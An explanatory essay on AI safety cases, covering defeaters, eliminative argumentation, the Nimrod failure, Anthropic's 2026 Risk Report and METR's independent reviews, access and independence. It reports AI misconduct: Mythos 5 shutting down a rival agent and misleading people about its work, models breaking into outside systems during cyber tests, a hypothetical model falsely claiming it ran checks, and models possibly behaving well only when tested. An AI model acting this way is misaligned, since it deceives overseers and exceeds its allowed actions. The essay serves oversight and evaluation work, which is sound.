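Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence, or the argument connecting them. Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model for programming over the next six months and claims that the model is not deceptive. Its evidence is 1,000 test scenarios in which the model could have gained by lying and apparently never did. Its argument is that a deceptive model would have lied at least once.

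| Target | Defeater | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | In ordinary use, the model told an engineer that it had run checks it never ran | Showing that the model made an honest mistake |
| The evidence | The software crashed in 200 scenarios, and the company counted them as clean | Running those scenarios again |
| The step between them | A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ended | Showing that the model can't tell tests from real work |

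Only the lie to the engineer is a reason to think the model is deceptive. The crashes and the possibility that the model recognised the tests just weaken the company's grounds for thinking it isn't.

The last defeater weakens the argument most, because more testing of the same kind can't remove it. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% chance that the model is deceptive, and thinks a deceptive model that didn't recognise the tests would pass them all 2% of the time. A clean result then lowers the 10% to about 0.2%. But if there is a 50% chance that a deceptive model would recognise the tests and behave well throughout, the clean result lowers it only to about 5.4%, and no number of further clean tests of the same kind could bring it below about 5.3%.

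METR raised this doubt in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed with the company mainly because models may notice that someone is testing them.

The company could also give up the claim about deception and argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments for AI safety into four kinds: the model is unable to do great harm, other measures would stop it, it is trustworthy, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is probably the easiest to test today, but the argument no longer holds once models become capable enough.

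### Counting doubts

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method based on defeaters, called eliminative argumentation. The developer lists every reason to doubt the claim and tries to remove each one. Confidence depends on how many of the doubts the developer has removed. If the company in the example reran the crashed tests and explained the false statement to the engineer, it would have removed two doubts out of three. The remaining doubt could be the important one, so this doesn't mean there is a 67% chance that the model is honest. The method's advantage is that this doubt stays on the list, and another thousand tests that don't address it add no confidence.

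The share of doubts removed doesn't account for doubts that no one raised. A careful reviewer who thinks of 40 doubts and removes 36 therefore appears to have a weaker case than a careless one who thinks of three and removes them all.

Two reviewers working separately can roughly estimate how many flaws they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found, so perhaps the second found half of all the flaws, which would make 20 in total. Together they found 16, leaving about four. Software engineers have used this calculation when inspecting code. It assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Reviewers who think alike tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the two had read the same papers and found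 nine flaws in common, the calculation would suggest that they had missed almost nothing, even if they had missed many.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in 2017. They showed that the methods could produce implausible answers and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. A written list of unresolved doubts is probably more useful than a single number calculated from it.

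### The record in other industries

Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. This is weak evidence for the method, because such disasters were already rare and the industry changed its equipment and management too. When Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, reviewed the subject in 2011, she found few careful studies of whether safety cases work.

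The best-known failure concerns the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely prepared. The case covered the part of the aircraft where the fire probably began and rated the danger there as tolerable.

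Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems presented the job as finished although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, an outside adviser that was supposed to check the work independently, signed it off without reading BAE's reports.

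Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them much shorter. Leveson went further, arguing that anyone who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so engineers should try to show that it is unsafe instead. That would help, although Nemeth's experiments suggest that people assigned to object are less effective than people who sincerely disagree. A more basic problem with the Nimrod safety case was that nobody involved seems to have expected it to change whether the aircraft flew.

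### What Anthropic claimed in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the form of a safety case. Its section on misalignment deals with the danger that a model pursuing the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, and rests on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities.
2. The misalignment Anthropic already knows about will probably do little harm.
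3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that Anthropic has missed, will probably do little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or limited to certain situations.
6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from hidden misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour.
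7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. There is little risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low, whereas in February it had called it very low. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026) connects the change to how Claude Mythos 5, the company's newest model at the time, behaved in tests. When several AI agents had to compete in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival. It also misled people about the quality of its work.

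Anthropic supports the third claim with four weaker ones. It argues that its experience with earlier models and its tests of the new ones are each evidence that hidden misalignment is unlikely. It also argues that its work on adversarially designed training and its examination of the training it actually used are each evidence that hidden misalignment is somewhat unlikely. If these four reasons are separate, together they could justify "very unlikely". But if models can recognise tests, the results for earlier and new models could both be wrong for the same reason, and the combined support would be much weaker. Anthropic lists this possibility among its limitations, along with the chance that capabilities or behaviour could change suddenly as models grow. It also had Claude review the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this was not an outside review.

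### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved a method after hearing from the company, but its conclusions stayed the same.

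Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on their view that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

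They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That matters for the fifth and sixth claims, which depend on catching a misaligned model before it does serious damage. Anyone who read only the public report would have viewed those claims too favourably, and couldn't have found the mistake by reading more carefully.

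METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore only a small part of its review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 30% chance of being dangerously misaligned, that safeguards would fail to stop it half the time, and that it has a 1% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe if they failed. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.15%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 7.5%, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. To repeat its July verdict for a stronger model, Anthropic would need much better evidence about alignment and safeguards, which is where METR found the report weakest.

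A similar gap had appeared in May, when METR (2026) reviewed another section, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research.

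### Other reviews since 2025

Anthropic started this practice with a trial. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of the company's models taking actions that lead to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. Two other Anthropic researchers and METR reviewed the report. METR's staff read unredacted drafts, got written answers to their questions and interviewed people at Anthropic for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both organizations revised their documents during the process, and METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk.

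METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extends this idea to the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Reviewing several companies together makes it harder for any one of them to treat its own habits as normal.

A review can also improve a company's evidence before the reviewers have written anything, because preparing for it can expose defeaters. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. The company had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, it found some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481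 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The most thorough review so far came out in November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That finding is more worrying than any METR reached from documents alone.

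### Access

METR began both its October and November reviews under older terms, though it saw more for the November one. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a newer arrangement that gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They now have company laptops, office space and most of the tools Anthropic's own risk assessors use. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

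Employee-like access lets reviewers look for evidence that the company didn't think to include. Someone who reads only a safety case can challenge the steps in its argument, but can't easily discover that 200 tests crashed. Such access would also have let METR check whether the withheld examples of weak monitoring were typical, instead of relying on the company's selection.

### Independence

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, provides good evidence that reviewers' incentives matter. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and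 the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

METR takes no money from AI companies, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it has others. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the November study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's new rules would require that person to step aside. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

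Anthropic says, reasonably, that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. But METR's reviews depend on access that Anthropic chose to give and could withdraw. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, who work inside large banks, but examiners have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave. Even examiners can grow too close to the people they supervise. An internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis found its staff too deferential to banks.

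### Freedom to publish

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material was important to its findings. Under the newest terms, METR needs no approval to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of how models are built.

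These terms stop a company from hiding a bad verdict, but readers may still be unable to check a published one. In November Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for METR's finding that the company's AI development had roughly doubled in pace. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He has a point, since publishing them could increase the danger METR was measuring.

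Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that publishing evidence matters more than having outsiders certify companies' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that those claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were doing a poor job. This last benefit would have been useful with QinetiQ, because outsiders could not distinguish its approval from a careful one.

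Her objection applies more to today's safety cases than to the format. A company that has to specify its setting and answer named defeaters will find it harder to stay vague. But a well-organised argument can make thin evidence look stronger than it is, so reviewers should be free to say that a question has no good answer yet.

### A decision that can still change

Anthropic's August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. A finding of high risk would have come three months after 15 July. It could still have led Anthropic to restrict those models or change its plans for the next ones, but it couldn't have stopped anything the models had already done.

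Reviewing each model just before release would not solve this, because companies use powerful models internally first. This is one reason to prefer regular reviews of a whole company, which METR (2026) recommended in June. But a company could start using a much more capable model the day after a regular review ends, so it would help to also review any model that crosses an agreed threshold, before staff or other AI systems rely on it widely.

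An offshore platform can't operate until the regulator accepts its safety case, and no AI company faces a similar rule. Anthropic and five other companies have signed a White House agreement to have independent evaluations, but agreeing to be evaluated doesn't commit a company to act on the results. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that under that version of its safety rules, Anthropic promised only to work towards comprehensive outside review and could change the rules whenever it liked.

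A company could give a voluntary review more influence by deciding in advance what it will do after each possible verdict. For example, it could promise that if reviewers reject its argument about monitoring, it will not give the next model more independence until they have checked the fixes. It would also have to name the person who could overrule the reviewers and publish that person's reasons for any decision to do so.
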